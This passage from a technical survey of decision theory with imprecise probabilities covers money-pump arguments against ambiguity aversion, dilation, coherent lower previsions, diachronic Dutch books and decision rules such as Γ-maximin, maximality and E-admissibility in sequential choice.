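Later arguments against ambiguity aversion also had gaps. Elga and Gustafsson mention a 2009 example by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in which an ambiguity-averse agent ends up with a dominated plan, but only because it is naive. Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton showed in 1993 that ambiguity aversion conflicts with dynamic consistency, but they assumed most of Savage's axioms. Elga and Gustafsson wanted an argument that assumes much less.

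They assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and stay so when it learns something. It is ambiguity-averse about H and U in the sense that

1. it prefers the bet on H to the bet on U, and
2. it prefers the bet against H to the bet against U.

The main further assumption is Learning Elimination, the condition that once the agent has learned that a proposition is true, its preferences depend only on what the options pay in the states that remain possible. For example, if a lottery draws a number from 1 to 500 and the agent learns that the number was either 5 or 18, it no longer matters what its ticket would have paid for 200. This condition is weaker than Savage's sure-thing principle, which is a form of independence for an agent's preferences before it learns anything. Defenders of ambiguity aversion often reject the sure-thing principle but can accept Learning Elimination.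 Machina's agent violates Learning Elimination because it still cares about payoffs in states that it knows didn't happen.

Now suppose the agent is about to learn whether H and U have the same truth value. Assumptions 1 and 2 guarantee that it can't treat either answer as negligible.

If the answer is yes, the bets on H and U pay the same in every remaining state, so the agent is indifferent between them. It's also indifferent between the bets against H and U.

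If the answer is no, exactly one of H and U is true. The bet on H now pays the same as the bet against U, and the bet on U pays the same as the bet against H. Because the agent's preferences are complete, there are only two possibilities:

- It finds the bet on U at least as good as the bet on H. Then it does so whichever answer it gets, although it now prefers the bet on H.
- It prefers the bet on H to the bet on U. Then it must also prefer the bet against U to the bet against H, because these pay the same as the other two in reverse. So it finds the bet against U at least as good as the bet against H whichever answer it gets, although it now prefers the bet against H.

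Either way, for some options X and Y, the agent now prefers X to Y but knows that it will find Y at least as good as X whatever it learns. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal.

They turn the reversal into a money pump by giving the agent X minus a small fee. The agent can pay a second small fee to stop there, or it can learn the answer and then choose between keeping what it has and switching to Y. After learning the answer it would switch, because Y is then at least as good as X and therefore better than X minus a fee. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch and, before learning the answer, prefers X minus two fees to Y. It therefore pays the second fee, although it could have kept X minus one fee by refusing every offer.

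This argument uses less backward induction than Seidenfeld's. Critics often object that backward induction requires an agent to expect that it will choose rationally even after it has chosen irrationally. Elga and Gustafsson assume only that the agent chooses rationally at points it can reach without a mistake. They also give a version for naive and myopic agents, but neither version applies to resolute agents.

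Elga and Gustafsson's argument doesn't cover someone who uses ambiguity only as a tie-breaker, because that person wouldn't pay even a tiny fee to avoid it. They also concede that showing that exploitable agents are irrational takes further work, including a proof that agents without ambiguity aversion can avoid money pumps.

### Paying not to learn

The coin and the drug show what happens to each kind of agent. Under a model that gives U the probability u, the chance that H and U are both true is 0.5u, and the chance that both are false is 0.5(1 − u). These add up to 0.5 whatever u is. So if the agent learns that H and U have the same truth value, Bayes' rule gives

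π(H | same) = 0.5u / 0.5 = u,

and if it learns that they differ,

π(H | different) = 0.5(1 − u) / 0.5 = 1 − u.

The agent started with a precise probability of 0.5 for heads, but either answer leaves it with a range from 0.3 to 0.7, an effect called dilation. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers expected utility for an agent with precise probabilities. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, ask whether an agent that expects dilation should refuse free information, or even pay someone not to tell it.

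Pedersen and Wheeler argue that dilation is less mysterious than it looks, because it can happen only if the agent's models allow some dependence between the two events. The coin is independent of the drug under every model, so learning whether the drug works would leave the probability of heads at 0.5. But the coin isn't independent of whether H and U match. If u is above 0.5, a match is evidence for heads, and if u is below 0.5, it's evidence for tails. The agent doesn't know whether u is above or below 0.5, so it can't tell whether the answer is evidence for heads or tails.

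Suppose a sophisticated Γ-maximin agent holds the bet on H less a fee of 1, which is worth 49. It can pay another 1 to stop there, or it can learn whether H and U match and then swap its bet for the bet on U for free. After either answer, the lowest expected value is 29 for its own bet and 30 for the bet on U, so it would swap. The agent foresees this and now values the bet on U at 30. Paying to stop leaves it with 48, so it pays. It would pay any fee below 19 to stop. If it had refused both the payment and the swap, it would have been 1 better off in every state.

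An inertial agent that follows the unanimity rule behaves differently. If H and U match, the bet on U pays exactly 1 more than the agent's own bet in every remaining state, so the agent swaps. If H and U differ, its own bet is worth more when u is 0.3 (69 against 30), but the bet on U is worth more when u is 0.7 (70 against 29). The agent therefore has no preference and keeps its own bet.

| What the agent does | What it ends up with | Expected value before learning |
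|---|---|---|
| Pays the second fee | Bet on H less 2 | 48 under every model |
| Refuses every offer | Bet on H less 1 | 49 under every model |
| Learns, swaps only if H and U match | Bet on H, less 1 if they differ | 49.5 under every model |
| Learns, swaps either way | Bet on U | 30 to 70 |

The inertial agent therefore has no reason to pay. Learning the answer is worth 0.5 to it under every model, and it never ends up with less than if it had refused everything. An agent without inertia might also swap when H and U differ, and end up with the bet on U. It has no preference between that and paying the second fee, so its preferences allow it to pay but never require it.

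The version for naive and myopic agents starts with the bet on U plus 1. A Γ-maximin agent of either sort values this at 31 and trades it for the bet on H less 1, which it values at 49. After learning the answer, it trades that for the plain bet on U, which leaves it 1 poorer in every state than when it started. The inertial unanimity agent refuses the first trade because its original bet is worth 71 if u is 0.7.

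### Where the asymmetry stops

Elga and Gustafsson's argument doesn't apply to the unanimity rule, because assumptions 1 and 2 can't both be true under that rule. If every model gives the bet on H a higher expected value than the bet on U, then every model gives H a higher probability than U, and so gives the bet against U a higher expected value than the bet against H.

Nor can such an agent have an anticipated preference reversal of any other kind, as long as it updates model by model. Under each model, the expected value of an option is an average of its expected values after the possible answers:

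E_π[X] = π(E) · E_π[X | E] + π(not E) · E_π[X | not E].

If Y were at least as good as X under every model after either answer, it would also be at least as good under every model before the answer, so the agent couldn't have preferred X.

But the agent can still lose a preference when it learns something new. Before learning whether H and U match, it prefers the bet on H to 45 in cash, because the bet is worth 50 under every model. After either answer, the bet is worth anything from 30 to 70 depending on the model, so the agent has no preference between the bet and the cash. Its choice then depends on its status quo.

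This can make even an inertial agent pay not to learn. Suppose it holds 45 in cash. It can swap this for the bet on H less 1 now, or it can wait, learn whether H and U match, and then swap the cash for the full bet on H. If its status quo is whatever it holds, it will refuse to swap after learning the answer. If it's sophisticated, it foresees this and swaps now, because the bet less 1 is worth 49 to it and the cash only 45. This leaves it 1 worse off in every state than if it had waited and then swapped.

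The agent avoids this if it treats its plan as the status quo. It plans to wait and swap, which is worth 50 under every model. After learning the answer, it has no reason to abandon that plan, because keeping the cash isn't better under every model. A resolute Γ-maximin agent could follow the same plan, but only by turning down cash that it would then prefer.

Agents with incomplete preferences can still be vulnerable to money pumps. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson's case for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, so an agent with preferential gaps can reject the completeness premise. But his case for completeness assumes neither transitivity nor independence, and it uses money pumps that directly target preferential gaps.

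## Avoiding sure loss over time in the theory of lower previsions, 1975 to 2013

Statisticians arrived at an agent much like Bewley's by asking what prices an agent would pay for bets. Peter Williams set out the theory of lower previsions in 1975, building on Bruno de Finetti's betting account of probability, and Peter Walley developed it in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. The theory gives an exact test of whether buying bets at the prices an agent accepts at one time can guarantee it a loss. Prices accepted at different times are harder to test, because the agent may change its mind in between.

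### Two prices and a status quo of no bet

A gamble is any payoff that depends on the state of the world, in units that the agent values equally. "Prevision" is de Finetti's word for expected value. The lower prevision of a gamble f, written P̲(f), is the agent's highest buying price, in the sense that it will pay anything below P̲(f). The upper prevision P̄(f) is its lowest selling price. Selling f amounts to buying −f, so

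P̄(f) = −P̲(−f).

An agent with a single probability has equal lower and upper previsions. The agent with two rain models has a lower prevision of 1 and an upper prevision of 3 for the rain ticket, and it doesn't trade at prices in between.

This is inertia, with not betting as the status quo. De Cooman (2022), in *Imprecision*, calls a gamble desirable if the agent strictly prefers it to the zero gamble, which he treats as the status quo. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2018) describes that status quo as making no transaction. At a price of 2, the agent can't rank buying the rain ticket against making no transaction, so it doesn't buy.

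It makes little difference here whether Bewley's status quo is a ticket or a whole plan, because payoffs are additive. An agent that holds g and could have f instead compares the swap f − g with no swap, and accepts if P̲(f − g) > 0, whatever else it holds.

A Γ-maximin agent compares the lower previsions of f and g instead, so in the example of the coin and the drug it would swap the bet on the drug for the bet on heads. But the swap itself has a lower prevision of 50 − 70 = −20, so an agent that accepts only desirable gambles would decline it.

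### Prices that guarantee a loss

Antonucci (2012), in *Imprecise Probability Theory*, gives the example of a ticket that pays €100 if he has a child. Somebody who would pay €95 for it and €55 for the opposite ticket would spend €150 to win €100.

An agent avoids sure loss if no finite list of purchases has this effect. For all gambles f₁, …, fₙ that it has priced, with repeats allowed,

max over ω of Σᵢ [fᵢ(ω) − P̲(fᵢ)] ≥ 0,

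where ω is a state of the world. In words, there must be at least one state in which the agent doesn't lose overall. (With infinitely many states, the maximum becomes a supremum.)

Coherence demands more. For any priced gamble f₀ and any whole number m ≥ 0,

max over ω of { Σᵢ [fᵢ(ω) − P̲(fᵢ)] − m[f₀(ω) − P̲(f₀)] } ≥ 0.

If this condition fails for some positive m, the purchases the agent already accepts commit it to paying more for f₀ than its stated price. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2009) explains that a coherent agent can't raise its price for a gamble by thinking through the trades it already accepts.

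Suppose the agent prices the rain ticket, the dry ticket and a double ticket, which pays 9 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't.

| Buying prices | Rain ticket | Dry ticket | Double ticket | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | Sure loss |
| Corrected | 1 | 1 | 2 | No sure loss, but incoherent |
| With natural extension | 1 | 1 | 3 | Coherent |

At the first prices, the rain and dry tickets together cost 4.5 and return 4. The corrected prices avoid this loss, but the double ticket is equivalent to two rain tickets plus 1 in cash, so an agent that will pay 1 for each rain ticket should pay 3 for the double ticket.

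Natural extension finds prices like this. It gives each gamble the highest price to which the agent's existing prices already commit it:

E̲(f) = the largest α such that f − α ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ[fᵢ − P̲(fᵢ)] in every state, for some λᵢ ≥ 0.

For the double ticket, α is 3 because buying two rain tickets at 1 each gives exactly the double ticket minus 3. Natural extension can't repair the first attempt, because those prices lead to a loss of 0.5 in every state, and multiplying that loss by a large enough λ would justify paying any price for anything.

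Once an agent has priced every gamble, coherence comes down to three rules, which de Cooman lists:

- P̲(f) is at least the worst payoff of f.
- P̲(f + g) ≥ P̲(f) + P̲(g).
- P̲(λf) = λP̲(f) for every λ ≥ 0.

The main theorem is that prices satisfy these rules exactly when there is a closed convex model set Π with

P̲(f) = min over π in Π of E_π[f].

One direction is easy. The model that is worst for f needn't be the worst for g, so the minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima. The other direction uses the same theorem about convex sets as Bewley's proof. Prices avoid sure loss exactly when at least one model gives every priced gamble an expected value no lower than its price. The first attempt fails this test because rain would need a probability of at least 0.625 and dry weather at least 0.5, which add up to more than 1. *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* (Miranda,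 2008) therefore treats prices, sets of probabilities and sets of desirable gambles as three representations of the same assessments.

The agent therefore buys on the same terms as Bewley's agent, and its purchases can't add up to a sure loss either.

### A price that depends on the forecast

Suppose tonight's weather forecast will be either wet or dry. Let B equal 1 if the forecast is wet and 0 if it is dry. The agent can already agree to buy f for c on the condition that the deal is called off unless the forecast is wet. This deal pays B(f − c), and the conditional lower prevision P̲(f | B) is the highest c at which the agent will accept it now.

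Suppose every model gives a wet forecast a positive probability, bounded away from zero, and write c for P̲(f | B). The lower prevision of B(f − c) can't be negative, because the agent accepts the deal at every price below c. It can't be positive either. If it were δ > 0, the agent would pay δ/2 in advance for B(f − c), and paying δ/2 only if the forecast is wet would be at least as good. It would then accept the deal at c + δ/2, although c was supposed to be the limit. So

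P̲(B(f − P̲(f | B))) = 0.

This is the generalised Bayes rule. *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions* (2016) shows that the rule remains necessary under some weaker standards of consistency, although the equation may then have more than one solution.

The rule gives the same result as updating each model separately. Under a model π, the expected value of B(f − c) is π(B)(E_π[f | B] − c). The lowest of these values across the models is zero exactly when c is the lowest value of E_π[f | B].

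For example, suppose both rain models give the forecast a 3/4 chance of being right, whatever the weather. A wet forecast raises the probability of rain from 3/4 to 0.9 under π₁, and from 1/4 to 0.5 under π₂. The rain ticket then has a conditional buying price of 2 and a conditional selling price of 3.6. A dry forecast lowers the probability to 0.5 under π₁ and 0.1 under π₂, so the buying price is 0.4 and the selling price is 2. These prices are coherent too, since conditioning a coherent set of desirable gambles gives another coherent set, as *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) explains.

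### Why this doesn't fix tomorrow's prices

When the agent accepts a called-off bet today, coherence relates that commitment to its other commitments today, but doesn't determine what the agent must pay for a new rain ticket tomorrow. In Walley's theory, P̲(f | B) is also the price the agent would accept if it learned only B, but this still describes its present attitude to information it might receive. *Quantum mechanics* (2016), which bases quantum theory on desirable gambles, makes the general point that the axioms of probability don't cover how beliefs change over time.

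A change of prices can cause a sure loss only if some bets are still open when the prices change. De Cooman describes trees that have a separate set of models at each point, and *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) connects Walley's theory with Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's game-theoretic account of probability. Suppose the agent bets at each point only on the next observation. If its prices there avoid sure loss, at least one possible observation leaves it no worse off. Following such an observation at every point gives a path on which the agent doesn't lose overall, even if its prices at different points are unrelated.

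### What a bookmaker needs to know

The standard argument for updating by Bayes' rule uses bets of this kind. Philosophers call it a diachronic Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Maher (1992) explains in *Diachronic Rationality* that, unlike in an ordinary Dutch book argument, the bookmaker doesn't offer all the bets at once.

Suppose an agent has a single probability of 1/2 for rain and thinks the forecast has a 3/4 chance of being right. Conditional on a wet forecast, it now values the rain ticket at 3, but after a wet forecast it will actually value the ticket at 2.4. Today, a bookmaker sells it a rain ticket for 3, with the sale taking effect only if the forecast is wet, and a side bet that costs 0.3 and pays 0.6 if the forecast is wet. The agent considers both fair. After a wet forecast, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 2.4, so the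 agent loses 0.6 on the ticket and gains 0.3 on the side bet, for a net loss of 0.3. After a dry forecast, the agent also loses 0.3, the price of the side bet.

The bookmaker needs to know in advance that the agent's price after a wet forecast will be below 3, but doesn't need to know more about the weather than the agent does. If the price were going to be above 3, the bookmaker would have to take the other side. An agent that hasn't settled how it will revise its prices may not give anybody this information.

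Skyrms replies in *Coherence* that doubts about whether cunning bettors exist concern the dramatic device, not the underlying logic. This reply seems less convincing for bets made over time, because an agent with no settled plan for revising its prices may have no inconsistency today for the bookmaker story to illustrate. *Coherent frequentism* (2009) lists several writers who consider Dutch book arguments over time much weaker than those about a single moment.

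A gap between buying and selling prices can let the agent with two rain models depart from its planned prices without a sure loss. Conditional on a wet forecast, it plans to buy rain tickets for up to 2 and sell them for at least 3.6. Suppose that after a wet forecast it instead buys for up to 2.4 and sells for at least 2.8, but that after a dry forecast it would have updated as planned. The bookmaker can't profit by selling it a called-off ticket and then buying the ticket back, since the bookmaker would receive at most 2 and pay at least 2.8. Buying first doesn't work either, since the bookmaker would pay at least 3.6 and could sell the ticket back for at most 2.4.

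The agent can still face a sure loss even if the old and new prices overlap after each forecast. Suppose the agent will adopt a single probability of 0.9 for rain after a wet forecast and 0.1 after a dry one. Each number lies within the range that model-by-model updating gives. Today every model puts the chance that the forecast is right at 3/4, but tomorrow the agent will put it at 0.9 whichever forecast comes. The bookmaker can therefore pay the agent 0.76 today for a bet that pays 1 if the forecast is right, and sell it back for 0.89 tomorrow, so the agent loses 0.13 in every state.

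The agent avoids sure loss exactly when at least one of today's models, updated by Bayes' rule, is in the agent's new set after every possible forecast. This assumes finitely many states, closed convex sets of models, and models that all give every forecast a positive probability. Under such a model, every bet the agent accepts on either day has a positive expected value, so the bets can't add up to a loss in every state. If no such model exists, the theorem about convex sets gives a gamble that the agent will accept today and pay to get rid of tomorrow, whatever the forecast. In the example, a probability of 0.9 after a wet forecast requires π₁ and 0.1 after a dry one requires π₂, and no mixture of the two gives both.

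Model-by-model updating always meets this condition because it keeps every model. An agent with a single probability has only one model to keep, so if it still has a single probability tomorrow, it must have updated by Bayes' rule.

### Goldstein's temporal sure preference

The statistician Michael Goldstein proposed temporal sure preference, a principle that doesn't involve a bookmaker. An agent has a sure preference for f over g at a later time if it knows now that it won't strictly prefer g to f then. The principle is that an agent with this sure preference shouldn't strictly prefer g to f now.

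For an agent with precise expectations, a short argument shows what this implies. Let X be an unknown quantity and Y the agent's own expectation of X tomorrow, which it doesn't yet know. Suppose the agent must estimate X and pays a penalty equal to the squared error. Tomorrow it will prefer the estimate Y to the estimate Y + c, for any fixed c other than zero. So it shouldn't strictly prefer Y + c today, which means that

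E[(X − Y − c)²] − E[(X − Y)²] = c² − 2cE[X − Y] ≥ 0.

This can hold for every small c, positive or negative, only if E[X] = E[Y]. The agent's expectation today must equal the expectation it expects to have tomorrow. This condition is weaker than Bayes' rule, because it doesn't fix how tomorrow's expectation depends on the evidence. According to *Coherent frequentism*, Goldstein accepts Dutch book arguments about a single moment but doesn't think logical thought requires coherence over time.

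Goldstein's principle is too strong for an agent with preferential gaps. The agent with the coin and the drug knows that dilation will remove its preference for the bet on heads over 45 in cash, so the principle would rule out that preference today.

A version that suits desirable gambles is that an agent that is sure to find a gamble desirable tomorrow should find it desirable today. Model-by-model updating satisfies this for the same reason that it rules out anticipated preference reversals. The agent is sure that tomorrow it will want f for slightly less than tomorrow's buying price, so today's buying price for f must be at least the lower prevision of tomorrow's. In the coin example, the agent will pay up to 50 today and knows that it will pay only up to 30 tomorrow. This is allowed, but a known rise from 30 to 50 would not be.

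### Zaffalon and Miranda on when the agent commits itself

Abraham de Moivre and Thomas Bayes tried to justify conditioning by requiring present and future beliefs to be consistent. Zaffalon and Miranda (2013) reconsider this approach in *Probability and time* and find that whether it justifies conditioning depends on when the agent commits to its future behaviour.

If the agent commits to its future beliefs at the same time as it forms its present ones, it must use conditioning. A promise made today to buy f for c after a wet forecast is already a called-off bet, so the two can't have different highest prices. Zaffalon and Miranda use the term "strong temporal coherence" for the requirement that future beliefs equal present conditional ones. According to *Quantum mechanics*, which adopts the requirement, bets accepted at different times then can't make the agent a partial loser, one that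 loses in some states and gains in none. Miranda and Zaffalon (2013), in *Conglomerable coherence*, warn against confusing this requirement with Goldstein's temporal coherence.

An agent that commits to its future behaviour only later can do so in several consistent ways, some of which involve a change of mind. Zaffalon and Miranda think consistency over time is useful for guiding and evaluating assessments, but they don't conclude that rationality requires it in general. Precise probability can't represent the difference between committing now and committing later, and conditioning is then the only consistent rule. The Dutch book argument for Bayes' rule therefore depends partly on the assumption that the agent has a single probability both before and after it learns something.

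Fixing future behaviour in advance has another consequence when the agent might learn any of infinitely many things. De Finetti discovered in 1930 that if probabilities add up only over finitely many events at a time, the expected value of a gamble can lie outside the range of its conditional expected values. Suppose an agent treats two whole numbers symmetrically, with every number equally likely. It gives the second number a 1/2 chance of being larger. But once it learns the first number, whatever it is, the agent will be certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers don't exceed the first. It would sell a ticket that pays 1 if the second number is larger for slightly more than 0.5, and later buy it back for almost 1.

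Conglomerability rules this out. Walley required it, but Williams didn't, because he let agents combine only finitely many bets. Their theories coincide when there are finitely many states. Zaffalon and Miranda show that an agent that fixes its future behaviour in advance must satisfy conglomerability, which favours Walley. However, *Conglomerable coherence* gives an example of prices that pass Walley's test without fully satisfying conglomerability. Miranda and Zaffalon prove that this can't happen if every event the agent conditions on has a positive lower probability, or if its possible observations form finer and finer partitions. An agent that keeps learning and never forgets has such partitions, so the flaw matters less for a series of choices than for statistics in general.

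### Missed gains and bets that don't add up

Avoiding sure loss is a weaker demand than never forgoing a sure gain. The agent with two rain models can forgo a sure gain by refusing the rain and dry tickets at 1.5 each, but its prices are coherent. It would pay anything below 4 for the two together, but its separate buying prices add up to only 2, and coherence allows the price of a bundle to exceed the sum of the separate prices. An agent that never pays more for a gamble than the gamble's worst possible payoff is also coherent. Bookmakers can't exploit it, but it turns down almost everything, and strong temporal coherence doesn't change this.

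Some later work questions whether an agent that accepts two gambles must also accept their sum. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) points out that Williams and Walley get this requirement by assuming a linear scale for rewards. It may fail for large stakes, since somebody who would risk half their savings on either of two bets might not risk all of them on both. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) lists a companion work on "non-additive sequential dynamics". Adding gains and losses can mislead when they compound over time. If a fair coin decides whether an agent's wealth grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%, its expected wealth rises by 5% with each toss, but one win and one loss leave it with 90% of what it started with.

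## Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility in decision trees, 1988 to the present

Coherent prices determine which bets an agent should accept when the alternative is not betting, but not which of several options it should choose when none beats all the others under every model. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for making that choice, of which three matter most here. Γ-maximin, as before, chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the models is highest. E-admissibility, Levi's rule, permits an option if it is the best of all those available under at least one model. Maximality permits an option if no single alternative is better under every model.

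### One choice, three verdicts

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give one example in which the three rules permit different choices. Restated with the earlier tickets, the agent thinks the probability of rain is between 1/4 and 3/4, and can take the rain ticket, the dry ticket or 1.6 in cash.

| Option | Rain has probability 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
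|---|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dry ticket | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cash | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Γ-maximin requires choosing the cash, because either ticket could be worth as little as 1. Maximality permits all three options, because the cash beats the rain ticket under some models and the dry ticket under others. E-admissibility forbids choosing the cash, because under every model at least one ticket is worth 2 or more, which is more than the cash.

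So E-admissibility rules out the cash, the only option Γ-maximin allows. Comparing options two at a time also isn't enough to determine which are E-admissible. If the dry ticket weren't available, the cash would be permissible, because it beats the rain ticket when the probability of rain is 1/4.

Levi regards each model in the set as a permissible basis for choice, and the agent suspends judgement between them. The agent can defend taking the rain ticket by citing a high probability of rain, or the dry ticket by citing a low one, but no probability it considers permissible would justify taking the cash. Savage had defended a precursor of the rule for groups that must decide together. In a committee whose members each held one of the permissible probabilities, nobody would vote for the cash. When several options pass, Levi applies further tests, such as how much security each option offers.

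I find this persuasive about what the agent can defend, but one could reply that the agent can take only one ticket, and that whichever it takes could be worth less than the cash.

### What tossing a coin changes

The reply fails if the agent can randomise, for example by tossing a fair coin and taking the rain ticket on heads and the dry ticket on tails. Before the toss, this plan is worth 2 under every model, so maximality now forbids the cash as well.

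Walley proved the general result that maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same options if the model set Π is convex and closed and the agent may choose any lottery over its options. The easy half is that every E-admissible option is maximal, because an option that is best under some model can't be worse than an alternative under every model.

For the other half, suppose there are finitely many basic options and g is best under no model. Imagine a game in which an opponent picks a model π and the agent picks a lottery h, and the agent scores E_π(h) − E_π(g). If the opponent moves first, the agent can always get a positive score, since something beats g under any given π. Because Π is closed, there is a smallest such score, and it is positive too. Both sides choose from convex sets and the score is linear in each choice, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the order of moves doesn't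 matter:

min over π of max over h of [E_π(h) − E_π(g)] = max over h of min over π of [E_π(h) − E_π(g)].

The right-hand side is therefore positive as well. This means that a single lottery h beats g under every model, so maximality forbids g.

The same argument applies to plans in a decision tree. If no other plan, and no lottery over plans, beats a given plan under every model, then that plan is best under some model in Π. An agent that follows the plan does what an agent with only that model could do. Anyone who thinks this behaviour is irrational would have to say the same about an agent with a single probability.

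In Bewley's theory, adding mixtures of models to Π changes no preferences, but it can change which options are E-admissible. Suppose Π contains only the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, and the cash is 2.5. Under each model, one of the tickets is worth 3, so the cash is not E-admissible. But no lottery over the tickets beats the cash under both models. Adding the probability 1/2 makes the cash E-admissible, because both tickets are worth only 2 under that model.

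Schervish and colleagues also give an example of what can go wrong when Π isn't closed. Three options tie under one model on the edge of the set. Without that model, one of the options is never best, yet no lottery over the other two beats it under every remaining model. So that option is E-admissible only if the set includes the edge model, but it is maximal either way.

### A ticket bought at 40 and sold at 31

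All three rules offer some protection against sure losses. Schervish and colleagues call a bet favourable if the rule requires the agent to take it over no bet. They prove that no finite collection of favourable bets can lose in every state, using an argument much like the one about Bewley's accepted trades. The proof doesn't cover an agent that has already bought something and must choose between keeping it and selling it.

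In the earlier example of the coin and the drug, H means that the coin lands heads and U that the drug works, with a probability u between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose a ticket that pays 100 if H is true costs 40. After buying it, an agent learns whether H and U agree, and can then sell the ticket for 31. The news dilates the probability of H, which becomes u if H and U agree and 1 − u if they differ, so the ticket's expected value could be anything from 30 to 70.

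| Plan | Expected gain if u = 0.3 | Expected gain if u = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't buy | 0 | 0 |
| Buy and keep | 10 | 10 |
| Buy, sell only if H and U agree | 10.5 | −9.5 |
| Buy, sell only if they differ | −9.5 | 10.5 |
| Buy, sell either way | −9 | −9 |

For example, an agent that sells only if H and U agree gets 31 half the time and otherwise keeps a ticket worth 100(1 − u). The plan's expected gain is 0.5 × 31 + 0.5 × 100(1 − u) − 40 = 25.5 − 50u.

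A naive Γ-maximin agent buys the ticket and intends to keep it, because that plan has the highest minimum in the table. Whatever the news is, the ticket's lowest expected value afterward is 30, so the agent sells it for 31 in cash and is certain to lose 9. A sophisticated Γ-maximin agent foresees the sale and doesn't buy, and so gives up a plan worth 10 under every model.

Maximality and E-admissibility permit the same choices when there are only two options, and here both permit the agent to keep or sell the ticket at each node. Selling is best under models with u no higher than 0.31 if H and U agree, and under models with u no lower than 0.69 if they differ, so selling is not best at both nodes under any single model. Under every model, an agent that sells either way is 19 worse off in expectation than one that keeps the ticket.

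It's hard to say where such an agent goes wrong, because it only ever reaches one of the two nodes. Suppose H and U agree and the agent sells. It has lost 9, but it would also have lost 9 under the permissible plan of selling only when H and U agree. The agent departs from that plan only in what it would have done if H and U had differed.

Inertia avoids the problem. The agent buys the ticket because buying and keeping it is worth 10 under every model. Whatever the news, 31 in cash is no better than the ticket under at least one model, so the agent keeps the ticket.

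### Whole plans and backward solutions

One way to solve a tree is to list every plan, work out its expected value under each model, and apply the rule once to the whole list. The other is to work backwards from the final choices. The agent applies the rule at each one and discards the options that fail it. It then combines the remaining options into longer plans, applies the rule to those, and repeats this until it reaches the start.

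In the ticket tree, the two methods agree for maximality. When the agent works backwards, keeping and selling are both permissible at each of the last two nodes, so it can't discard either. Combining these choices gives four plans, besides not buying. Under every model, always keeping the ticket beats both always selling it and not buying it, so those two plans drop out. The remaining three are the plans that maximality permits from the full list, and E-admissibility permits the same three.

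Γ-maximin gives different answers under the two methods. Applied to the full list, it selects buying and keeping. Applied backwards, it rejects keeping at both nodes, which leaves only selling, and it then selects not buying. This conflict can arise unless the set of models is "rectangular".

Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, give exact conditions for the two methods to agree in every tree. Apart from some technical details, there are four:

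- If the agent removes options that the rule forbids, the rule's verdict on the others stays the same.
- If the rule forbids an option in a short list, it also forbids it in any longer list.
- If the rule permits a plan, it also permits the rest of that plan once the agent has reached a later node.
- If two options pay the same in every state that is still possible, the rule treats them alike.

Γ-maximin violates the condition about later nodes, since the plan it ranks highest includes keeping the ticket, but it forbids keeping the ticket once the news arrives. This happens because Γ-maximin violates independence, and its complete ranking of options doesn't prevent this.

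*Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) shows that working backwards through a tree selects the same plans as comparing whole plans under maximality and E-admissibility, but not always under Γ-maximin or interval dominance. Interval dominance forbids an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent a choice between 2 and 1 on heads, and a bet worth between 30 and 70 on tails. Working backwards, the agent discards the 1. But the whole plan of taking 2 on heads is worth between 16 and 36, and the plan of taking 1 is worth between 15.5 and 35.5. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance permits taking 1 when whole plans are compared.

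Their main example is a walk in the Lake District. With a waterproof, the walk is worth 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather; without one, it is worth 5 and 20. The walker can first buy a newspaper with a forecast. Each model in the set is a mixture that gives 90% weight to one fixed distribution and 10% to an arbitrary one. Under the fixed distribution alone, the newspaper would be worth buying at any price below 1.2. Under the whole set, maximality requires buying it at a price of 0.5, and the two methods agree. By the same calculation, maximality requires the purchase at any price below 0.58, forbids it above 1.58, and allows either choice in between.

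### What agreement between the methods doesn't guarantee

Agreement between the methods is a weaker condition than Hammond's requirement that an agent behave at each node as it would if the tree began there. Huntley and Troffaes call Hammond's requirement subtree perfectness and prove that it requires a complete ranking of options. Maximality and E-admissibility can't satisfy it because they don't always rank options completely.

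Their counterexample has the same structure as the route from A+ to B to A. Every choice in a permissible plan is itself permissible, but some permissible choices, such as taking A once the agent holds B, aren't part of any permissible plan.

The ticket tree has a related problem. Each sale belongs to a permissible plan, so instructions that list the permissible choices at each node must list selling at both nodes. They therefore permit the plan of selling whichever node is reached, which is dominated. Only a list of whole plans can exclude that plan.

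Huntley and Troffaes concede that only the agent's own resolve holds it to such a plan, so this kind of solution may suit someone who gives instructions to others in advance. They think subtree perfectness is desirable and should not be abandoned lightly. They also describe an alternative that Seidenfeld proposed for agents that can't commit themselves. Where several choices are permissible at a later node, the agent treats its choice there as a chance event about which it knows nothing. In the ticket tree, buying could then lead to a certain loss of 9, so the agent may decline a ticket that would be worth 10 more than its price if kept.

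### The value of free information

*A contrast between two decision rules* (Seidenfeld 2004) compares Γ-maximin with E-admissibility, and one difference concerns free information. In the earlier example, a sophisticated Γ-maximin agent paid not to learn, and in the ticket tree it would pay almost 10 to avoid hearing whether H and U agree.

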